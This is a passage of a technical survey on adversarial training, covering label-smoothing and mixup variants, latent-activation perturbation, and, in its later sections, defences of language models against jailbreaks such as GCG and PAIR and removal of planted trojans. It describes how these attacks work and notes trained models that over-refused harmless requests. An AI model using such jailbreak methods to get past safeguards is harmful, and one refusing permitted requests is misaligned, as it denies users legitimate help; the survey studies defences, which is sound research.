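Zhang and Xu use η = 0.5. For a cat image whose partner is a dog in a ten-class problem, the second term gives 0.5/9, or about 0.056, to every class except dog, and the first term gives cat a further 0.5. The target is 0.556 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.056 for each of the other eight classes. If the partner is another cat, the second term excludes cat instead, so the target is 0.5 for cat and 0.056 for each of the other nine classes.

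The perturbed picture still shows a cat, since no pixel moved by more than ε, but its features have moved towards a dog's. The label therefore gives "dog" no probability, which trains the network to undo that movement. Giving "dog" some probability would reward the network for being swayed by the perturbation.

With ten equally common classes, averaging the targets over partners gives the same result as ordinary label smoothing at a strength of 0.5, the value that feature scattering uses. For a cat image, the partner is also a cat one time in ten, so the average target for cat is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Any other class gets 0.056 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.05. Adversarial interpolation adds only the rule that the partner's class gets no share of the smoothing on a given image.

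The zero in the altered label could also let the network learn a shortcut. A one-step perturbation towards a dog may carry a recognisable trace of "dog", the same class that the label sets to zero. The network could learn to detect this trace and lower the dog logit. Its training loss would fall, but an attack that left a different trace, or none, would not trigger the same response. This would resemble label leaking, except that the perturbation would reveal the partner's class instead of the true one. This possibility is inferred from the formula, and the random noise and changing partners may well prevent it.

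It is also odd that the label changes by the same amount however far the attack moves the features. Even when they barely move, the weight on the partner's class drops to zero and the true class loses almost half its weight.

### The precursor: attacking the image and the label

The idea of altering both image and label comes from Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. (The same two people wrote the feature scattering paper, with their names in the other order.) They extend the min-max problem so that the inner search may change the label too:

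min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ and y′ of L(θ, x′, y′) ].

The image x′ must stay within ε of x. The label y′ must remain a set of probabilities, and no entry may move by more than η.

Their motive was the size of the loss gradient. On CIFAR-10 test images, the squared length of the gradient with respect to the pixels averaged 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for a PGD-trained one. Wang and Zhang therefore hypothesised that a robust network needs both a low loss and a small gradient. A first-order approximation connects this with their method. The loss on the altered pair is at most about

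L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁ + η · ‖∇ᵧL‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ∇ᵧL is the gradient with respect to the label. Training against changes to image and label should push down all three terms. Adding the gradient to the loss as an explicit penalty would be more direct, but it requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute in large networks.

A weak point of the hypothesis is that its reasoning also describes gradient masking. Wang and Zhang reason, correctly, that if the gradient is extremely small, gradient-based attacks will probably fail however many steps they take. They argue that their networks don't mask gradients, because attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than attacks with full access. This rules out one symptom of masking, but another result is more worrying. Long attacks on the gap between logits hurt their CIFAR-10 networks more than equally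 long attacks on cross-entropy did, which was not true of the PGD-trained baseline. They also concede in an appendix that gradient size separates defended networks from undefended ones but cannot rank the defended ones.

Bilateral Adversarial Training creates its images with a one-step targeted attack. The target is the most confusing class, which is the wrong class that the network gives the highest probability. The attack starts from a randomly perturbed image, moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the loss on that class, and then projects the result back within the perturbation budget.

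Kurakin and colleagues aimed their attacks at the least likely class to avoid label leaking. Wang and Zhang found that this made the attack weak, presumably because a small change can seldom turn an image into something that looks very different. Against a network trained on FGSM with a random start, a single step towards the least likely class left 75.5% of images correctly classified, while a step towards the most confusing class left 55.4%, almost the same as FGSM. This suggests a drawback of choosing partners at random in adversarial interpolation, since only some of them will come from the class that the network finds most confusing.

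To see what prevents label leaking, they trained six networks using three one-step attacks, each with and without a random start. Without a random start, the FGSM-trained network was 99.1% accurate under FGSM, far above its 55.2% on clean images, and 0% accurate under seven-step PGD. Training with attacks that target the least likely class collapsed in the same way, but targeting the most confusing class did not. With a random start, none of the three collapsed, and training with FGSM and with the most confusing class gave 48.0% and 48.4% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Either a random start or targeting the most confusing class was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and the random start could account for most of the final method's stability.

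Neither precaution is reliable at larger budgets. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, label leaking and masking were still severe in one-step training, so it was replaced with two steps of 8 levels each. Similar problems occurred on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 12 or 16.

**The label.** For a fixed image, cross-entropy is a weighted sum of vₖ = −log pₖ, with the label entries as weights. Moving weight from the true class to an unlikely class therefore raises the loss most. The exact maximum would put all the moved weight on the least likely class. Wang and Zhang spread it instead, giving each wrong class k the share

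sₖ = (vₖ − vₘ + γ) / Σⱼ(vⱼ − vₘ + γ),

where m is the most confusing class, the sum runs over all wrong classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The most confusing class gets almost nothing, because its numerator is only γ. The new label gives ηsₖ to each wrong class and 1 − η to the true one.

They do not fix η directly. They require the true class to keep at least β times the weight of any other class, and take the largest η that allows this:

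η = 1 / (1 + β · s_max),

where s_max is the largest share. For CIFAR-10 they use β = 9. If the wrong classes are equally likely, each share is 1/9 and η is 0.5, and the rule reduces to label smoothing. If nearly all the weight would go to one class, η falls to about 0.1. The method is thus more cautious about the label when the change would favour a single wrong answer.

Suppose the network gives a cat image 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 1.25% for each of eight other classes. Dog is the most confusing class. The table compares the resulting labels, with a dog as the partner in adversarial interpolation:

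| Class | Predicted | Label smoothing, 0.5 | Bilateral | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.529 | 0.556 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Each other class | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Cross-entropy on the prediction | – | 2.09 | 2.33 | 2.23 |

With the original label, the loss would be 0.51. All three soft labels raise it sharply, and most of the increase comes from smoothing.

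The bilateral and interpolation labels are nearly the same here because both give almost no weight to the class the attack pushes towards. Wang and Zhang chose their bilateral formula because this discourages the network from predicting that class. They also tried a simpler formula that makes each share proportional to vₖ, which would give dog about 0.016 in this example. In their shorter training runs, the chosen formula did better by 1.4 to 2 percentage points under multi-step attacks.

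The two rules give different labels when the partner is not a dog. The bilateral label depends on the network's current predictions, so it changes as the network learns, and it always withholds weight from the wrong class the network rates most likely. The interpolation label depends only on the two original labels, so if the partner is a truck, truck gets 0 and dog gets 0.056, however close the network is to predicting "dog".

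Wang and Zhang also compared their adversarial labels with plain label smoothing. Under a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 43.4% with the original labels, 53.3% with label smoothing of 0.5 and 55.3% with the adversarial labels. About five-sixths of the gain came from smoothing, and one-sixth from choosing which wrong classes receive the weight.

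## What happens when samples are mixed as well as attacked?

Adversarial interpolation training pairs images as mixup does but does not blend their pixels. Several other methods both blend and attack images. Nearly all of them use PGD or something very similar, so they change what PGD is applied to more than they replace it. They differ mainly in whether they mix before or after attacking and in how they label the result.

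### Mixup without an attack

Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of two images and of their labels:

x̃ = w·xᵢ + (1 − w)·xⱼ, ỹ = w·yᵢ + (1 − w)·yⱼ.

For each pair of images, the program draws a weight w between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, Beta(α, α). With α = 1, all weights are equally likely. A smaller α favours weights near 0 or 1, where one image dominates. If w = 0.7 for a cat and a dog, the mixed image is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the target output is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

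Mixup alone gives some protection against FGSM but almost none against PGD. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) tested it against both attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Mixup cut the error under FGSM from 56.9% to 32.6%, but the error under 20-step PGD only fell from 100% to 99.3%.

Even the gain against FGSM may come more from the soft labels than from mixing the images. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks with and without soft labels. Mixup reached 21.1% accuracy under FGSM with soft labels and 3.9% without. Soft labels without mixing raised accuracy from 4.6% to 16.7%. A one-step attack can't show whether soft labels made these networks more robust or only made their gradients less useful. Under PGD, the mixup network's accuracy was 6.2%.

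### Mixup as a push in a random direction

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on the cat-dog blend is 0.7 times the loss for the answer "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog". *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* uses this to split mixup into simpler steps. In directional adversarial training, an image moves part of the way towards another image and keeps its original label. The blend has the same average effect as two such moves. One moves the cat 30% of the way to the dog, with the label "cat" and weight 0.7. The other moves the dog 70% of the way to the cat, with the label "dog" and weight 0.3.

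If mixup draws its weight from the density p(w), the equivalent directional training draws the share that an image keeps of itself from

q(w) = w · (p(w) + p(1 − w)).

For uniform p this gives q(w) = 2w, so an image's average weight is two-thirds. The two procedures then have the same expected loss, and their actual losses converge as the number of pairs grows. The paper also lets the label weight differ from the image weight. This larger family, Untied MixUp, covers every form of directional adversarial training, and some of its members outperformed ordinary mixup.

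This method is only loosely adversarial, because the direction comes from a random partner and not from a search for one that raises the loss. The moves are also far larger than any usual perturbation budget. Under q(w) = 2w, an image makes up less than half of the blend a quarter of the time, so the network is trained to output "cat" for a picture that is mostly dog. Other draws label the same picture "dog", and the network does best by giving each class a probability in proportion to its share of the blend. Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) add in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* that moves along the lines between images miss the small cube around each image where attacks take place.

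### Why mixup loss bounds adversarial loss

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* that the mixup loss is approximately an upper bound on the adversarial loss for small attacks. They expanded the mixup loss to second order around each training image, which gives the ordinary loss plus penalties on the first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. These penalties are at least as large as those in a similar expansion of the adversarial loss.

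For a linear classifier with two classes, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let the logit be f(x) = θ·x, and shift the pixel values so that the average training image is zero. By the equivalence above, mixup trains on w·x + (1 − w)·r with the label of x, where r is a random training image. Averaged over r and w, this input is w̄·x, where w̄ is the mean share that x keeps. The loss is convex, so its average is at least the loss at the average input. Replacing x by w̄·x lowers the size of the logit by (1 − w̄)·|f(x)|. If the classifier gets x right, this does as much damage as the worst perturbation whose Euclidean length is

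ρ = (1 − w̄) · ‖x‖ · |cos(θ, x)|.

Mixup loss is therefore at least as high as the loss under attacks of that length. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues replace θ with the gradient of the logit. Their argument requires a second-order approximation, two classes, and a network of piecewise-linear units without constant terms. The approximation was close on the small artificial dataset they tested.

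The bound covers only small attacks. For an image with d pixel values, changing each value by at most ρ/√d keeps the total length of the perturbation within ρ. When α = 1, 1 − w̄ is 1/3, so if pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 typically lie 0.25 from their average, the guaranteed budget per value is about 0.083 times the cosine between the image and the gradient. A budget of 8/255 would require a cosine of about 0.38. Two unrelated directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image have a cosine of around 0.014, which gives a budget of 0.3/255.

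Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine for a small network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. During training, the smallest value rose from about 0.00002 to 0.06, and several points exceeded 0.8. However, high cosines are much easier to get in ten dimensions than in 3,072. They conclude that mixup by itself helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones, and leave PGD to future work.

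Mixup loss also cannot get close to zero. With two equally common classes and mixing weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all pairs mix the classes, and even perfect predictions on those pairs have an average loss of 0.5. The lowest possible mixup loss is therefore 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so even at that minimum the bound would allow 36% of the training images to be misclassified under attack.

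### Attacking first, then mixing

Lamb and colleagues added mixup to PGD training to recover the clean-image accuracy that PGD training loses. For each batch, their method, Interpolated Adversarial Training, computes the mixup loss on the clean images. It then attacks the images with seven-step PGD, mixes the attacked images and their labels, and computes the loss again. It updates the weights using the average of the two losses. A second version uses Manifold Mixup, which blends activations at a randomly chosen layer instead of always blending pixels.

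On CIFAR-10, the clean error was 4.43% without adversarial training, 12.32% with it and 6.45% with interpolation added. The error under 20-step PGD barely changed, at 54.87% without interpolation and 54.89% with it. The PGD baseline also trained on both clean and attacked images, so clean images alone do not explain the improvement. However, robustness fell on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where pixel mixup lowered the wide network's clean error from 6.1% to 3.5% but raised its error under 20-step PGD from 53.5% to 58.4%, an increase that Manifold Mixup avoided.

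One explanation from Lamb and colleagues is that mixing enlarges the training set. Another is that it makes the network discard more incidental detail. To test the second explanation, they froze each network's features and trained a small second network to match 10,000 images with random labels, which should be harder if the features hold little detail. The small network matched 92.1% of the labels using features from ordinary training and 97.0% using features from PGD training, but 71.0% using features from Interpolated Adversarial Training with Manifold Mixup.

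They also looked for gradient masking. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 raised the error only from 45.0% to 45.6%, and attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones. These tests used a smaller network, and the long attacks had a budget of 5/255. The interpolated network had a lower error than the PGD-trained one at a budget of 1/255 (17.9% against 21.4%) but a higher error at 10/255 (78.5% against 74.7%).

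Later AutoAttack results are worse. In *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the method on ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and measured 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 47.3% for PGD training. On a wide network they measured 50.9% under 20-step PGD but 11.5% under AutoAttack, and 3.9% at the end of training. A gap that large is a typical sign of gradient masking. Lamb and colleagues' tests could easily have missed it because they used a smaller network, and on ResNet-18 accuracy under the two attacks differs by only about five points.

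Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, got a milder result on ResNet-18, 41.3% against 44.7%. They attribute it to the order of the steps. If δᵢ and δⱼ are the perturbations that PGD found for the two images, the blend has the perturbation w·δᵢ + (1 − w)·δⱼ, which is not necessarily the worst one for the blend. At w = 0.5, a pixel that one attack brightens by 8 levels and the other darkens by 8 does not change. If the two attacks are unrelated, this happens to about half the pixels.

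The order of mixing and attacking may not be the main reason robustness fell. Bunk and colleagues also tested attacking first and then mixing, but left out the half of the loss computed on clean images. Their network reached 46.6% accuracy under a shortened AutoAttack, against 47.3% for PGD training. This suggests that training on clean images accounts for much of the drop, although the two experiments also differed in other settings.

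### Mixing an image with its own attack

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, do without a partner image. They run ten-step PGD to find a perturbation δ, extend it to twice its length, and pick a random point on the line between the clean image x and the far end, x + 2δ. They call that far end the adversarial vertex. The training image is

x̂ = w·x + (1 − w)·(x + 2δ) = x + 2(1 − w)·δ,

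with w uniform between 0 and 1. Half the training images thus go further than the PGD perturbation itself. The true class gets a target of w + 0.1·(1 − w), and the other classes share the rest equally. With ten classes, the label at the vertex is 0.1 for every class and carries no information. At w = 0.5, the image is the ordinary PGD example and the true class gets 0.55, the same target that feature scattering uses.

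The method uses no relations among training examples. It is meant to counter a kind of overfitting, which Lee and colleagues analyse in a simplified model where one input feature predicts the class well and many others predict it weakly. In a small sample, some weak features look as reliable as the strong one. Adversarial training then drives the weights on the remaining weak features to zero, although small positive weights would do better on new data. Soft labels should keep those weights from reaching zero.

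On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Vertex Mixup raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 93.2% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.3% to 58.2%. When PGD attacked the gap between logits instead of cross-entropy, the gain was about half as large, from 47.4% to 53.6%. Ordinary label smoothing on PGD examples reached 50.6% under that attack, so it explains roughly half of that smaller gain. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training, and suggest training on more varied attacks.

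For variety, a second version of the method uses feature scattering instead of PGD. It reached 82.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 69.5% under a 100-step attack on the logit gap, compared with 69.7% and 58.3% for feature scattering alone. The paper reports no AutoAttack results for either the PGD or the feature scattering version.

The combination's accuracy under attack depends heavily on its labels. The best setting gives the true class a label value of 0.5 on the clean image and 0.7 on the attacked one. Lowering the second value to 0.3 cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 82.3% to 57.7%, while clean accuracy barely changed. This is likely because the best setting trains the network to become more confident in the true class as an image moves in the attack's direction. The loss then tends to fall along that direction, which could mislead a gradient attack without making the network much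 more robust.

### Mixing first, then attacking

The other order is to blend the images and then attack the blend, so that the search raises the loss on the image the network will actually train on. For a given weight w, both orders can reach the same images. If δᵢ and δⱼ both stay within ε, so does w·δᵢ + (1 − w)·δⱼ, and choosing δᵢ = δⱼ reaches every point in the cube around the blend.

**Choosing which images to mix.** The Guided Interpolation Framework of Chen and colleagues mixes attackable images, which PGD can push into a wrong class, rather than guarded images, which it cannot. Fewer training images remain attackable as training goes on, and after the learning rate drops, their share falls quickly while robust accuracy on test images starts to decline. The framework therefore collects the images that were attackable in the previous epoch, mixes them in pairs with w fixed at 0.5 and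 the two labels weighted equally, and attacks the blends with ten-step PGD. Each batch is half blends and half ordinary attacked images.

A blend counts as attackable if the attack makes the network predict a class that neither source image belongs to. About 90% of the blends met this condition throughout training. However, the link between the share of attackable images and robustness is only a correlation. The share of attackable training images shrinks as the network fits the training set, so this decline would accompany overfitting whether or not it caused the overfitting.

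The gains shrink under stronger attacks. On ResNet-18, guided interpolation raised accuracy by 2.5 points under 20-step PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, from 52.5% to 53.4%. With a one-step training method, it raised accuracy under PGD from 46.1% to 48.4% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 43.7% to 41.9%.

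Bunk and colleagues run PGD through the mixup operation. They compute the gradient of the loss on the blend with respect to both source images, perturb each image within its own cube, and let PGD adjust the mixing weight w as well. They keep w between 0.65 and 1, so that one image dominates, and set the label according to w. Only adjusting w extends the attack's reach. Bunk and colleagues argue that separate perturbations let the attack explore a larger space, but that can't be right when w is fixed, for the reason given above. PGD even steps both perturbations in the same direction, because brightening a pixel in either image brightens it in the blend.

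Their results only partly fit this. Under the shortened AutoAttack, PGD training scored 47.3%, mixing and then attacking 47.1%, the joint method with a fixed weight 48.2%, and the full method 48.7%. The fixed-weight joint method's 1.1-point lead over mixing and then attacking must come from something other than reach, such as the starting points, the other settings or chance. On a wide network, the full method improved AutoAttack accuracy from 52.0% to 52.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class instead of 5,000, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 24.9% to 29.1%, but the fixed-weight version did just as well.

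A perturbation could also move the blended image closer to one of its source images, making the mixed label wrong. Bunk and colleagues tried setting the label according to the blend's position between the two attacked images, but this changed accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.05 points. A perturbation rarely lines up with the direction from one image to the other in a space with so many dimensions.

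IJSAT, a method by Lau and colleagues, mixes two images and attacks both the pixels and the latent code of the blend. The latent code is a list of numbers produced by a normalising flow, a network that can also convert the code back into exactly the same image. The attack changes each entry of the code by up to 0.02, and each pixel of the image decoded from the changed code by up to 8/255. It takes ten steps along the signs of both gradients, much as PGD does, and uses the usual mixed label. Because changing the code also changes the image, the total pixel change can exceed 8/255.

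IJSAT reached 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 44.7% for PGD training and 48.9% for TRADES. Mixup contributed almost nothing, since the joint attack scored 47.5% without it. The mixing was also light. If both parameters of the beta distribution were 0.1, as the stated setting implies, about four in five blends were at least 90% one image.

The table shows the change in CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percentage points, relative to PGD training in the same set of experiments. The figures from Bunk and colleagues use the shortened AutoAttack.

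| Method | Tested by | Network | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | −9.9 | −10.8 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Chen and colleagues | Wide | −2.8 | −39.5 |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | Lau and colleagues | ResNet-18 | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| Attack, then mix (no clean loss) | Bunk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
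| Mix, then attack | Bunk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| PGD through mixup | Bunk and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +3.9 | +1.4 |
| Guided interpolation | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Guided interpolation | Chen and colleagues | Wide | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| IJSAT | Lau and colleagues | ResNet-18 | +3.8 | +2.9 |

In every row, the method compares less favourably with PGD training under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD. Methods that attack samples after mixing them do better than those that mix after attacking, but only IJSAT gains more than 1.5 points, and its gain comes from the latent attack.

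### Does linear behaviour between classes harm robustness?

Chen and colleagues object to ordinary mixup because it trains the network to shift its prediction evenly from one class to another as one image fades into the other. They argue that a robust network should give the same answer throughout an image's neighbourhood and change it abruptly somewhere between the two images. In their plots for airplanes and trucks, the transition was sharp after PGD training but gradual when mixup was added. They fix w at 0.5 so that the network no longer has to match the intermediate points.

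This objection and the upper-bound result can both hold. Zhang and colleagues compare mixup with ordinary training under small attacks, while the objection concerns networks that PGD training has already made robust to much larger ones. Lamb and colleagues extend the bound to that case. They show that, under similar assumptions, the mixup loss on attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss when a small further perturbation follows the original attack. Such a bound implies that the adversarial loss is low when the mixup loss is low, but not that minimising the mixup loss gives a lower adversarial loss than minimising the adversarial loss directly.

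Linear behaviour itself probably does little harm near the training images. If a cat and a dog picture differ by 0.8 at the pixel where they differ most, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can go only 4% of the way from one to the other, which lowers the probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.96. The harm more plausibly comes from predictions becoming less confident further out. Where the network assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog, the logits are only 2.2 apart, and an attack in some other direction needs to close only that gap.

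The experiments give the objection limited support. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a fixed weight of 0.5 beat random weights under 20-step PGD. But adding ordinary mixup to PGD training also improved accuracy under that attack, despite the linear behaviour. In the AutoAttack comparison by Bunk and colleagues, mixing with random weights before attacking left robust accuracy almost unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. Any harm to robustness from linearity was thus about as large as the benefit of the extra images, or both were negligible. Separating the two effects would require comparing fixed and random weights on the same selected images under AutoAttack.

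## What changes when hidden activations are perturbed instead of the input?

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation use features to decide how to change an image, but they still change its pixels. Other attacks run the clean input through the first part of the network and then alter the resulting activations. Researchers call both kinds feature-space attacks, although the altered activations may not correspond to any real image.

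Attacks on activations usually keep PGD as the optimiser and change the space that it searches.

### Perturbing a layer

Choose a layer, and write h for the part of the network up to that layer and g for the rest, so that the prediction is g(h(x)). A training step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the activations h(x) of the clean input.
2. Add a perturbation δ and compute the loss of g(h(x) + δ).
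3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the budget ε. Repeat for several steps.
4. Keep δ in place and update the network's weights to lower the loss.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min over θ of the sum over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

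Ordinary adversarial training adds δ to the input, so its loss is L(g(h(x + δ)), y). This method differs only in adding δ to the hidden activations h(x), so it keeps the min-max structure, which feature scattering does not have. The search also takes less computation at later layers, because each step needs gradients only through g. Like PGD on pixels, the method attacks each example separately.

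### Activations that no input produces

A budget for activations doesn't correspond to a budget for pixels. Suppose a layer receives two pixels, p and q, and outputs p, q and p + q. With a pixel budget of 0.1, an attacker can raise both pixels and shift the outputs by (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). An activation budget of 0.1 per output forbids this shift because the third output moves by 0.2. But it allows a shift of (0, 0, 0.1), which no change to the pixels can produce, since the third output always equals the sum of the other two. An activation budget of 0.2 would allow every shift the pixel attacker can make, along with many more that are impossible to produce by changing pixels.

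In real networks, a layer's possible outputs rarely fill the whole space of activations, so a perturbation can produce activations that no input would. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because perturbing activations may provoke a failure even when testers can't find an input that causes it. However, some training may be wasted on activations that never occur. To reduce this risk, they clip perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch, though a small shift like (0, 0, 0.1) would usually stay within that range.

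Activations also have no fixed scale. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, multiplying a layer's weights and constant terms by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But a perturbation of fixed size between the two layers then has a tenth of its former effect. In principle, training could weaken the attack this way without making the network more robust. Casper and colleagues tried measuring perturbations relative to each unit's normal variation and found no clear difference in results. They conclude that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose on principle.

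### Latent layers of image classifiers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) based each layer's perturbation budget on how far PGD attacks on the input moved its activations. They recorded the largest shift in any of the layer's activations for each test image, then made the budget proportional to the average of these shifts. With these budgets, they found that the inner layers of PGD-trained networks were much easier to attack than the networks as a whole. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the inner layers' weakness, because the budget lets every activation move about as far as the most affected one did under a PGD attack on the image.

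They then fine-tuned PGD-trained networks on two losses at once, one from PGD on the pixels and one from PGD on a hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, two epochs of this raised accuracy under 10-step PGD to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after two more epochs of ordinary PGD training. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.8%. Replacing the hidden-layer PGD with random noise gave 47.0%, so the improvement depended on searching for a harmful direction. A single FGSM step at that layer gave only 48.8%.

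These figures are for the layer that worked best, but picking one of four layers at random for each update did almost as well, at 53.5%. The gain also held under 100-step PGD and under attacks that do not use the network's gradients, but the work predates AutoAttack and is now mainly of historical interest.

Hidden activations can also be perturbed without PGD. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) perturbs several layers, each by a fixed amount along the sign of the loss gradient at that layer. The method suits fast training because backpropagation computes all these gradients in one pass.

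Casper and colleagues aimed instead to protect against failures the developers had not foreseen. They planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong answer, in an ImageNet classifier. They fine-tuned it on clean images while perturbing either the pixels or, in latent training, the activations after the last convolutional block. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Most of the pixel-trained versions became more vulnerable to those 18 attacks. These results concern unfamiliar attacks and do not show that latent training beats PGD training within a pixel budget of 8/255.

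### Why text is awkward for PGD

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small gradient step on an embedding almost always produces one that matches no token, so attacks on real text have to search over discrete tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, adds a string of tokens to a request, uses gradients to choose candidate replacements for those tokens, and runs the model on hundreds of these candidates at every step.

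The usual goal of such attacks is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, used GCG inside its training loop. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings directly. The paper reports that R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, while CAT needs 20. Over a whole training run, CAT used about 700 times fewer passes.

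### Attacking the embeddings

The attack in CAT is targeted. For a harmful request x, the training data contain a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always the same short refusal. Ten gradient steps look for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely. Each token's embedding may move by at most ε in Euclidean distance, where ε is a small fraction of the average embedding length, such as 0.05 for the model Mistral-7B. Training then minimises

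−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ).

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third uses an ordinary request xᵤ and its answer yᵤ to keep the model useful. The second term has no lower bound, so it can keep falling as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and produced models that refused harmless requests, so they almost eliminate its effect once it passes a threshold.

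Their other method, CAPO, avoids the problem without ordinary requests. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. Let r be the log of the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, computed under attack in the trained model and without attack in the frozen copy, and let d be the amount by which r has risen. The loss is

(d − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when d = 2, so the training target is to multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4, and no more.

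Training on embedding attacks protected models against attacks made of real text. On Zephyr-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 75% to 5%. It also cut the success rate of PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, from 87.5% to 10%. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, stopped GCG completely, but PAIR still succeeded at least 40% of the time. CAT was less effective on Mistral-7B, where it lowered PAIR's success rate only from 90% to 77.5%. Each figure comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

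The perturbation was essential. Training the small model Gemma with CAPO's loss lowered GCG's success rate by 52.5 points with the perturbation, but by only 2.5 points without it. Training with a one-step perturbation lowered it by 62.5 points and showed no sign of the collapse that one-step training often causes in image classifiers, though GCG was the only attack tested. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation computed from only four models.

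### Does theory explain the transfer to text?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from N worked examples in its prompt. They train it against perturbed embeddings and bound its error when an attacker changes M of the examples themselves. The main term of the bound is proportional to

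(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

Here ρ is the attacker's budget at the input, ε is the embedding budget in training, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger ε makes this term smaller, so training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks on the input.

The model's inputs are continuous numbers that an attacker can change slightly, so it leaves out the main difficulty of text. Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction also permits a useless solution. If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε grows without limit, the prediction goes to zero for every input. No attack can change that prediction, but it is no more useful than a chatbot that refuses every request.

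Because of the bound, they added a penalty on the spread of the singular values. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, this preserved far more of the model's usefulness than CAT did, with slightly weaker protection, but on Llama-3.1-8B the penalised version was less useful than CAT. The penalised version also gives the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight that CAT does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. Varying the penalty's strength had little consistent effect, so the lower weight on the adversarial loss may explain much of the difference.

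### Attacking deeper layers

Casper and colleagues also applied latent training to Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers, and compared it with training on perturbed embeddings. Latent training was better at making the model forget undesirable text on one of two datasets and about equal on the other. For removing trojans, each method was better on one dataset, but some settings of both methods made the trojans harder to remove. The attacks were untargeted, meaning they only made the desired text less likely, and the study did not test jailbreaks.

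Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted. With c for the safe answer and r for the harmful one, PGD looks for perturbations that minimise

−log p(r) − log(1 − p(c)),

and training minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped, plus a term that preserves normal behaviour. The attack changes layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, but only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Each layer has its own Euclidean budget, which Sheshadri and colleagues chose by trying several values.

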